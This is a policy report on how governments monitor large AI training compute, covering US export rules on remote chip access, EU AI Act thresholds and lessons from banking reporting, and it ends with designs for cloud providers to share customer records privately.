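A second proposal, in September 2024, would have made the reports from developers and cluster owners quarterly. Companies would have told Commerce whether they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, and whether they planned to do either within six months. The question about plans would have been the most useful for early warning.

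President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become final. The proposal on cloud customers also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. The Commerce Department could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the reports on training.

Shell companies have also become harder to check. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the ownership-reporting rule that Egan and Heim had hoped would help cloud providers.

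### What developers must tell regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the largest must publish their safety policies, but the law does not require regular reports of compute.

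California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose and keep the records. SB 53 kept the compute threshold for developers but dropped this duty, leaving out cloud providers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns developers and uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify their models. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so it gives officials no legal right to anyone's compute records.

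The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. They must do so within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of knowing that it will. (In the Act, a "provider" is usually the company that develops an AI model or system, whereas in this report it is a firm that rents out compute.)

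In the earlier example, a developer with 38,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP after nine days of a 90-day run. Even if it had not foreseen this, it would have to notify the Commission by day 23. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate their compute in advance and so can know before training is complete that they will pass the threshold. If developers obey the law, the Commission should therefore hear about most such models well before the public does.

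The threshold applies to cumulative compute. According to the preamble, this includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning. A developer that splits a run among several cloud companies must still add up the compute used at each.

Responsibility is less clear when one company improves another's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the second company as the developer of a new model if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. Someone who improved a published model with an extra 1% of compute, as in the earlier example, would fall far below that threshold.

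Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand a developer's technical documentation, which must include the number of operations and the training time, and it can evaluate the model. It can also restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are aimed at the developer. The Act does not give the Commission a regular supply of cloud records to compare with the developer's figures, so it would have to learn of an undeclared run in some other way.

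The EU collects data from data centre operators to inform its energy policy. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report figures including their energy use and the volume of data entering and leaving. This would cover a cluster of 38,000 H100s, which would draw about a hundred times that much power. But operators report annual figures for the whole building and do not name customers.

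### How export law reached the cloud

Official advice left a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had long advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no hardware, software or technology.

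In January 2025, a few days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide distribution of chips through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It also offered data-centre companies a general authorisation to build abroad if they reported to BIS and limited where they put their chips. For example, an American company with this authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

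Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS instead issued guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under the guidance, supplying chips to an IaaS company that trained models for Chinese customers was a "red flag", a sign that the chips might serve a military or intelligence purpose. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List. The guidance did not set an amount of compute above which anyone had to act.

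The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a narrower demand in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a buyer to have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access. This has limited practical effect for now because Nvidia has stopped selling those chips to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

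### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment on it. The rule requires a licence for certain chip shipments, and companies need to know who the end users are to work out whether they need one. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) described a more direct duty than the rule contains, reporting that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users.

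National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main test. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

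TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, so the choice of number format does not change how much a chip counts towards the limit.

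According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it takes 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s each to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. For comparison, the small-order exception in the Diffusion Rule allowed each customer about 1,700 H100s a year.

The new limit is very low compared with the scale of frontier training. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26. They would draw a little under a megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed sellers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The limit is about a third of the 2,300 H100s that would trigger the strictest rate threshold Seferis and Fist considered. BIS can set it so low because it applies only to customers from particular countries.

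It also applies to the capacity a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. A provider therefore does not need to distinguish training from serving, with one exception. No licence is necessary if the chips only run a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays, and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. A provider that relied on this exception would need some way to tell whether its customer was using the chips only for that purpose.

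### Knowing the customer's customer

An American company that wants to sell servers to a cloud provider in Malaysia must ask how the provider checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the provider can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. The seller must then give BIS the evidence on request.

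The rule also applies to data centres that bought their chips long ago. If a provider in Malaysia begins to offer a Chinese company more than the permitted amount, the rule treats this as transferring the chips to a new use, so the provider needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Providers that were doing this before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

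Resellers cannot easily avoid the rule, because it also covers access through an intermediary. BIS goes further in its explanation of the text. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may also be needed if the data centre's customer is, for example, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. To comply, the data centre would have to know whom its customer is working for, which most of the identity checks described earlier would not establish.

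The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not left the country and there is no export for BIS to license. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that the text would not cover a Chinese company renting chips from an American provider's data centre in Virginia, but would cover the company if it rented the same chips from the same provider in Johor. The abandoned proposal of January 2024 would have covered the customer in Virginia.

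Another part of the rule creates something closer to a register of chip sales. Sellers now need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. For the first five countries, sellers can avoid the licence when the recipient belongs to an American company, but they must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore know fairly precisely how many chips American cloud companies are importing into these countries. The reports cover only the shipment, so they will not show who rents the chips afterwards.

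### Does the rule catch a split run?

The law partly covers computing power spread across several sites. The threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) can be met at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the sites do not need a dedicated cable between them.

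If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 15.8 million TPP and a licence is required. If the sites are unconnected, each provides only 7.9 million TPP and neither reaches the limit. If the sites belong to different providers and the customer uses low-communication training to work on one model at both, BIS might argue that the customer had linked them, because they would be sharing a workload. But each provider would see only 500 chips, and the rule gives neither a way to find out about the other, so the law may apply to such a split without producing any record that would reveal it.

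The low limit still makes it awkward to split up a large number of chips. A customer who wanted 38,000 H100s in groups of at most 757 would need 51 unconnected data centres.

A split among customers may be easier to catch. The passages that the law firms quote refer to access for covered "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale reads BIS as counting all such companies' access together. On this reading, ten Chinese companies that each rented 100 H100s from one data centre would together exceed the limit. This would stop a developer from evading the limit by dividing its work among shell companies, but it would also catch unrelated start-ups.

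### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had supported a bill to extend the Act to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the added authority, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale also points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for established data centres would lift.

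BIS describes part of the rule as a clarification. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now maintains that these words always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of its compute. It invites companies that have broken the requirement to report themselves. Under this reading, many past sales that the industry had thought lawful would have been illegal. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* says, citing CNBC, that Nvidia has told customers it won't sell to those who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. The largest chip seller therefore seems to be following the 50% threshold, whatever a court eventually decides.

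### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the argument about authority. It would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates their export, with licences and penalties, according to Wise (2026) in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The bill would not itself set a threshold or require a report. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two senators from each party had introduced the Senate's version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee.

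The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-November. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip measures to the annual defence bill, but not this one. Unless the Senate passes the Act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three, has much better prospects. It would make chipmakers track the location of their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. By early December it had cleared the last obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a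 defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this year's.

The strictness of the tracking would depend on what counts as proof of a chip's location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements by companies, or a signal from the chip itself. Front companies already fake their records, so a sworn statement would add little. The signal is harder to evade, and researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, found it was also the cheapest of the three.

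The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. But around the start of December it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its location software, which had been optional, and this makes it hard to argue that the requirements are unworkable.

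Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would mainly give Congress more say over chip exports. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres. If those provisions remain in the final text, they could give BIS some of the authority the stalled bill was meant to provide.

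### Britain, China and Malaysia

The United Kingdom has no law that makes developers or cloud providers report large training runs. The government had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement.

China regulates generative AI mostly according to who uses it. Under measures from 2023, a company must register its algorithm and undergo a security assessment if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. A company training a model for internal research is exempt, however much compute it uses. Chinese law also requires network operators to verify users' identities for a range of internet services and to assist the security authorities. The state can therefore probably obtain a cloud provider's records, although no published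 rule seems to require providers to report large training runs routinely.

Malaysia may soon require more disclosure from data centres. Its trade minister said in November that they would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare the two figures to check whether the chips a company had imported were plausibly still in its building.

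### Who reports what to whom

The laws on developers deal with split training runs by making the developer responsible for the total. Rules on chip sellers and cloud providers mostly cover each company's business separately. None of them requires unrelated providers to combine their records, and only the American rule on linked data centres adds up capacity at different sites.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Position in December 2026 | Adds up usage across providers? |
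|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cluster owners | Runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 per second | Commerce | Revoked | Developer counted the whole run |
| January 2024 proposal | US cloud providers | Large training runs by foreign customers | Commerce | Apparently never final | No |
| September 2024 proposal | Developers and cluster owners | Past and planned runs and clusters, every quarter | Commerce | Apparently never final | Developer would count the whole run |
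| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Serious safety incidents | State emergency office | In force | Developer counts the whole run |
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | That the model meets the threshold | European Commission | In force | Developer counts the whole run |
| November 2026 rule, data centres | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | Licence applications; customer checks on request | BIS | In force | Only across linked data centres |
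| November 2026 rule, monthly reports | Sellers to American companies in five countries | Chips shipped, recipients and end users | BIS | In force | No, it counts chips |
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers | Suspected diversion of chips | US government | Awaiting a vote in the defence bill | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until BIS writes rules | Left to BIS | BIS | Passed by the House only | Left to BIS |

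## How well has information-sharing worked in banking and cybersecurity?

American banks have reported on their customers to the government for more than fifty years, and Egan and Heim modelled their identity checks for cloud customers on banking rules. Investigators search the banks' reports constantly, but mostly to learn more about people they already suspect. Information-sharing in cybersecurity is looser. A 2015 law protects companies when they tell each other about attacks, but the benefits of this sharing are much harder to measure.

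### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

A bank must send the US Treasury a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if the bank suspects nothing. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the form has 57 fields and identifies both the person who handled the cash and the person they were acting for. Casinos and money-transfer businesses must file it too.

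Customers could avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, so since 1987 each bank has had to add up the day's cash transactions that it knows belong to the same person, across all its branches and cash machines. Splitting up transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is also a crime, even if the money was earned honestly. Somebody who deposits $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report has broken the law, although neither deposit would trigger one.

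Banks are supposed to notice such behaviour and file a suspicious activity report, which Congress authorised in 1992. These reports also cover possible money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. They take more judgement than cash reports, because an employee has to decide that something looks wrong and explain why.

About 335,000 businesses and other filers send reports to a single database run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

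Each bank adds up only its own transactions. If a customer with $27,000 in cash deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on the same day, none of them has to file a cash report. Three cloud providers that each host a third of a training run are in much the same position. Banking has no automatic solution. An investigator could connect the three deposits by searching the database for the customer's name, but only if all three banks had found their deposits suspicious enough to report.

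### Connecting one bank's records with another's

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, created two further ways to connect banks' records. Under section 314(a), an investigator with credible evidence that someone is involved in money laundering or terrorism can ask FinCEN to send the person's name to financial institutions across the country, which search their records and report any matches to FinCEN. Under section 314(b), banks that have registered with FinCEN can share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism directly with each other, and the law protects them from being sued for doing so.

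| Mechanism | What starts it | Use in fiscal year 2025 | Does it connect records from different banks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | 21.5 million reports | Only when somebody searches the database |
| Suspicious activity report | A bank's suspicion | 4.8 million reports | Only when somebody searches the database |
| Section 314(a) request | An investigator's suspicion of a named person | 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects | Yes |
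| Section 314(b) sharing | One bank's question to another | Cited in about 65,500 suspicious activity reports | Yes, among banks that take part |

The 314(a) requests went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each subject. Some of these matches may be for people who merely share a suspect's name, but this is still a good result for a system that leaves customer records with the banks.

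Voluntary sharing is much less common. About 7,200 institutions had registered under section 314(b), but only about 1,690 mentioned it in a suspicious activity report during the year. The reports that mentioned it made up 1.4% of the total. These figures understate how often banks share information, since banks may share it and then decide there is nothing to report. Even so, legal protection does not seem to have made sharing a routine part of most banks' work.

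### What investigators do with the reports

Officials searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched it in 94% of their cases. The FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime to a bank report, and 15.1% of its active investigations of international terrorism.

These figures show that reports and investigations often concern the same people, but not that the reports made a difference. A better test is how many investigations began with a report. According to FinCEN, reports started 11.7% of the investigations that the IRS opened that year. Of these, 89.3% came from a suspicious activity report and 9.2% from a cash report. Suspicious activity reports therefore started about 10% of all new investigations and cash reports about 1%, although banks file more than four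 times as many cash reports. A suspicious activity report was roughly forty times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation.

GAO found a similar pattern. Between 2020 and 2022, an average of 35 IRS cases a year originated from cash reports, or about one for every half a million reports filed. Few other agencies track how many of their cases start this way. Investigators using FinCEN's search system had opened only 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Some agencies also search copies on their own computers, so the total share opened must be higher, though it is probably still small.

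Investigators nevertheless value the cash reports. In GAO's survey of 327 law enforcement agencies, 60% of which replied, an estimated 91% considered these reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought this would have been about as efficient.

Cash-reporting rules can help catch criminals even when nobody opens the reports. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 reporting threshold and change their behaviour to stay below it, which makes them easier to catch in other ways. For example, a criminal may split cash into a series of smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring, and the odd pattern can attract a bank's attention. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year from 2019 to 2023.

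### Over-reporting and refused customers

Banks have strong incentives to report too much. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, including one on TD Bank, while a bank that files an unnecessary report loses only the time spent preparing it. The law lets banks exempt some low-risk business customers from cash reports, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so because justifying an exemption is slower, more expensive and legally riskier than filing the report. As a result, food shops, restaurants and petrol stations are the most common subjects of cash reports that record the customer's industry, and investigators open reports on these businesses less often than most others.

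Banks also over-report when they have to use their judgement. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, FinCEN and the banking regulators had to clarify that banks need to report possible structuring only when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a customer is trying to evade the rules. A Treasury official said at the time that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise".

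Much of the cost is in staff time and software. One large bank told GAO that it records who is making any cash transaction of $500 or more, in case the day's total later passes $10,000. Another bank described single reports that would have listed more than 750 people and businesses. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, complains that written accounts of suspicious activity take a lot of time and that law enforcement gives little feedback on whether they were useful. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* reports FinCEN's claim that it has saved $10 billion through deregulation. If that figure is roughly right, the rules were costing at least about that much.

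The $10,000 limit dates from 1972, and the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. An equivalent limit in 2023 would have been about $72,880. GAO calculates that such a limit would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. The American Bankers Association wants a limit of at least $30,000. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that in July 2026 members of Congress urged FinCEN's director to raise the limit, but that FinCEN's pending proposal to reform the rules would not do so.

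Some evidence counts against a higher limit. The IRS says the median amount in the cash reports it used in investigations was between $12,000 and $12,543, so more than half of those reports would not have been filed under a $30,000 limit. The IRS has little reason to favour fewer reports, because it benefits from them without paying to produce them, but its figures show that relevant transactions can be only slightly above a limit.

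This reporting can cause honest customers to lose their accounts. Banks have been expected to drop customers who appear in numerous suspicious activity reports, and JD Supra says this may have left some customers without access to banking. Cannabis businesses are an extreme case. Many American states license them, but federal law still prohibits the drug, so banks have to report on them even when they comply with state law. According to American Banker's *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds*, most of the owners and managers in GAO's six focus groups said that they and their employees had had difficulty with personal bank accounts and mortgages. Many banks that avoid these businesses said legal protection might make them more willing to serve some of them, but banks that serve them and banks that don't both said that lower compliance costs would matter a great deal.

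### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires much less of companies than the banking laws do. It allows them to share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attack came from, with each other and with the government, but does not require them to.

The law mainly removes reasons not to share. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its protections:

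- Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about threats.
- Nobody can sue them for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- Members of the public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests.
- Companies keep their trade-secret protection and legal privilege over what they share.
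- Federal agencies can use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

The Department of Homeland Security also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators directly between computers. Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late* reports that a 2025 GAO audit found that the seven lead agencies had done everything the law required, including removing personal information from shared data. This is evidence that the government complied with the law, but it doesn't establish that many companies contribute to the exchange or that the indicators arrive in time to stop attacks.

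The law's supporters mostly cite individual successes. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the attackers within the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. But they might have cooperated in a case this serious even without the law. An industry source quoted in WWT's *Vital cyber data-sharing law appears likely to expire amid looming government shutdown* acknowledged that it is hard to compare the current system with having none.

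Something close to such a comparison became possible when Congress let the law expire on 30 September 2025. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that companies might become reluctant to share. Congress restored the law six weeks later, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* concluded that the lapse had little real effect. This might mean that the protections matter less than companies claim, but six weeks is a short test. Many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law and had no reason to dismantle arrangements they had spent ten years building.

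Congress has since renewed the law only for short periods. The first extension ran out on 30 January 2026, and after another brief lapse Congress renewed the law on 3 February, with retroactive effect, until 30 September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes a third extension, which runs until 11 December 2026, and attributes the lack of a longer one largely to Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address his concerns about free speech.

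The House has included a renewal of the cyber information-sharing law until 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called that bill's future uncertain. Industry associations say the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, depends on the law's protections. A cloud company that built an expensive system for sharing customers' records would be taking a risk if it relied on protections that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

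Cloud companies do not pool all their information about security flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* notes that different clouds can share a flaw because they use the same open-source software. A researcher who finds a flaw in one cloud can report it to that provider and may receive a reward, but nobody systematically checks whether other clouds have it too. Providers have more to gain from exchanging information about flaws than from reporting their own customers, so the lack of a system for doing so is a discouraging precedent for voluntary sharing of compute records.

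### How far the comparison with compute goes

Compute monitoring would start with an advantage over banking, because five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. By contrast, the ten largest filers of suspicious activity reports submitted about 45% of them, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, and a huge number of smaller filers submitted the rest. Even if a complete pool of records also needed dozens of middle-sized clouds, there would be few enough providers for an authority to know each one.

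There would also be far fewer customers to examine than in banking. If a thousand customers were large enough to require a monthly report each, the government would receive 12,000 reports a year, which is less than 0.05% of what banks file and few enough for officials to read them all. But a cautious provider could do more harm than a cautious bank by refusing a customer, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has few alternatives, whereas a person whose bank closes their account can try hundreds of others.

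Banking experience also suggests that some customers will split their work to stay below any published limit. A provider would probably find this harder to notice than a bank does with cash. A series of $9,000 deposits looks odd because a business would normally deposit its takings together, but an order for 15,000 chips looks the same whether it is for a whole training run or a third of one.

A compute threshold would become outdated much faster than the cash limit. Inflation took 51 years to make $10,000 in 1972 equivalent to about $73,000. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in an estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of reaching a fixed number of operations would fall by the same factor in six years. GAO found that the number of cash reports had risen by about 62% since 2002, partly because of inflation. A government that was as slow to revise a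 compute threshold could receive many more reports about ordinary companies.

The comparison is weakest on what counts as suspicious. Banks look for signs of crimes that legislators have defined, and cybersecurity companies look for attacks that nearly everyone agrees are harmful, whereas training a large model is legal. A cloud provider could reasonably report a customer who had lied about its owners or its purpose, but beyond that it would have little idea what to look for. Banks over-report even with a legal definition and decades of practice, so providers with neither might report every large customer to protect themselves. Providers would also have far fewer past cases to learn from than banks, whose reports the FBI could connect to the convictions of 2,795 people in fiscal year 2025 alone.

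Section 314(a) avoids some of this difficulty because the investigator names the suspect and the bank only has to search for that name. A similar query to cloud providers could find all of a known company's rentals without creating a permanent pool of everyone's records. It could not find a developer nobody had thought to ask about, or one that rented through an unknown shell company, so early warning of unexpected training runs would have to come from another source.

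Compute records also contain more valuable secrets than most of what banks and security teams exchange. A cyber threat indicator describes the attacker and remains useful after an agency has removed personal information from it, but a compute record is useful because it shows which customer used how much computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also develop their own models. If they shared bookings, Google could learn from Microsoft's records when OpenAI was preparing a larger model.

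Cloud providers that share information about their customers with each other might violate antitrust law and customers' confidentiality. Egan and Heim therefore recommended that the US government publish guidance on what providers could share under antitrust law. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity law would probably not protect providers, because it covers information about cyber threats, and renting a large number of chips is not a cyber threat.

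## How could providers and government share information, and at what cost?

The information-sharing programme that Transformer mentioned would let a government detect customers who split a training run among several cloud providers. Several designs are possible, and they differ mainly in who can see the records.

### The case for sharing

Since providers already hold most of the necessary records, sharing them would cost less than building sensors into chips or posting inspectors in data centres. A government could also compare these records with developers' own reports. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training compute, but Heim and colleagues point out that it specified no way to verify the figures. They add that a developer acting unlawfully may not keep adequate records, so investigators might have to rely on the provider's.

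Sharing is most useful for runs that are large in total but modest at each provider. In the earlier example, a 90-day run uses 45,000 H100s rented in equal parts from three providers. The run takes 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but each provider can count only 4.6 × 10^25.

### Five arrangements

The table compares five ways of combining the records, assuming the customer gives all three providers the same company registration number. A customer that used three shell companies could defeat any of these arrangements unless somebody traced the companies' owners.

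| Arrangement | Who sees the records | Would it catch the three-provider run? | What it needs in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers report large customers to one agency | The agency sees them all | Yes, if providers report customers with 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | A statute covering domestic and foreign customers |
| Providers share directly with each other | Competitors see each other's large customers | Yes, if all three take part | Antitrust guidance or an exemption, and protection from customers' lawsuits |
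| An independent clearing house matches records | The clearing house sees them all, and the government sees only flagged customers | Yes, on the same condition as for an agency | A statute that compels reports and limits their use |
| The government asks all providers about a named customer | The government sees the answers, and providers learn the name | Only if somebody already suspects the customer | Existing powers for single requests, probably a statute for a standing system |
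| Providers match encrypted records | Nobody sees customers below the limit | Yes, if the method adds up usage and all three enter the customer | A duty to take part, and antitrust guidance |

Reporting to one agency is the simplest arrangement that would catch the training run in the example. Heim and Egan suggest that information should flow only from industry to government, which could ease antitrust concerns because providers would not see each other's data. The disadvantage is that the government would have a permanent list of the largest users of AI chips.

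Existing American law probably does not support such a list. Heim and colleagues explain that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only dealings with foreign persons, and only while the president maintains a national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from domestic companies to assess the country's industrial base, but they doubt this power extends to continuous reporting and verification.

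The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can disclose about their customers, may also be an obstacle. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, told the Commerce Department that the AI training reports the department had proposed that January appeared to violate this law. Congress could remove the conflict by writing an exception.

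Direct sharing between providers could begin sooner, since Seferis and Fist think providers might be willing to exchange key information before any authority required it. But this would give the information to the companies best placed to exploit it. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This is a weak precedent for sharing lists of large customers, because rivals could use the lists to pursue those customers. The Commission also opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024, so it would probably look closely at any exchange between them.

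An independent clearing house would keep the records away from competitors and show the government only the customers whose total usage across providers crossed a limit. The central body that Seferis and Fist propose could work this way. Replacing names with identifiers would do little to protect the largest customers, because only a few companies could have more than a million H100s. A clearing house would also be one more organisation to fund, secure and supervise.

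Queries about a named customer would work much as they do in American banking. Heim and colleagues think it would often be appropriate for providers to keep the records and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. Such queries would be most useful after investigators had identified a customer through a whistleblower or a surprisingly capable model.

### Matching records without revealing them

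Both Heim and Egan's comment and Egan and Heim's paper suggest a technique called private set intersection. It lets two organisations find the entries that their lists have in common without revealing the others. In one standard version, two providers would proceed as follows:

1. Each provider converts its large customers' registration numbers into very large numbers, using the same public formula. Call one of these numbers *x*.
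2. Provider A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and provider B raises each of its own to a secret power, *b*. They exchange the results.
3. Each provider raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power.
4. They compare the two lists. A customer of both providers produces the same final number on each list, because

**(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a**

The providers do this arithmetic modulo a huge prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. This makes it impractical to work out the secret powers or the customers from the numbers exchanged. Without the secret powers, the scheme would be easy to break because a US tax number has only nine digits. A computer could convert all billion possibilities with the public formula and look up each customer.

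Private set intersection finds shared customers but does not add up those customers' compute. To calculate the total, the providers could use secret sharing, in which each one splits its figure into random pieces that add up to it. In the example, each provider's figure is 46, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The first provider might split this into 70, −51 and 27, keep one piece and send one to each of the others. The other two providers do the same. Each provider then adds the three pieces it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total of 138.

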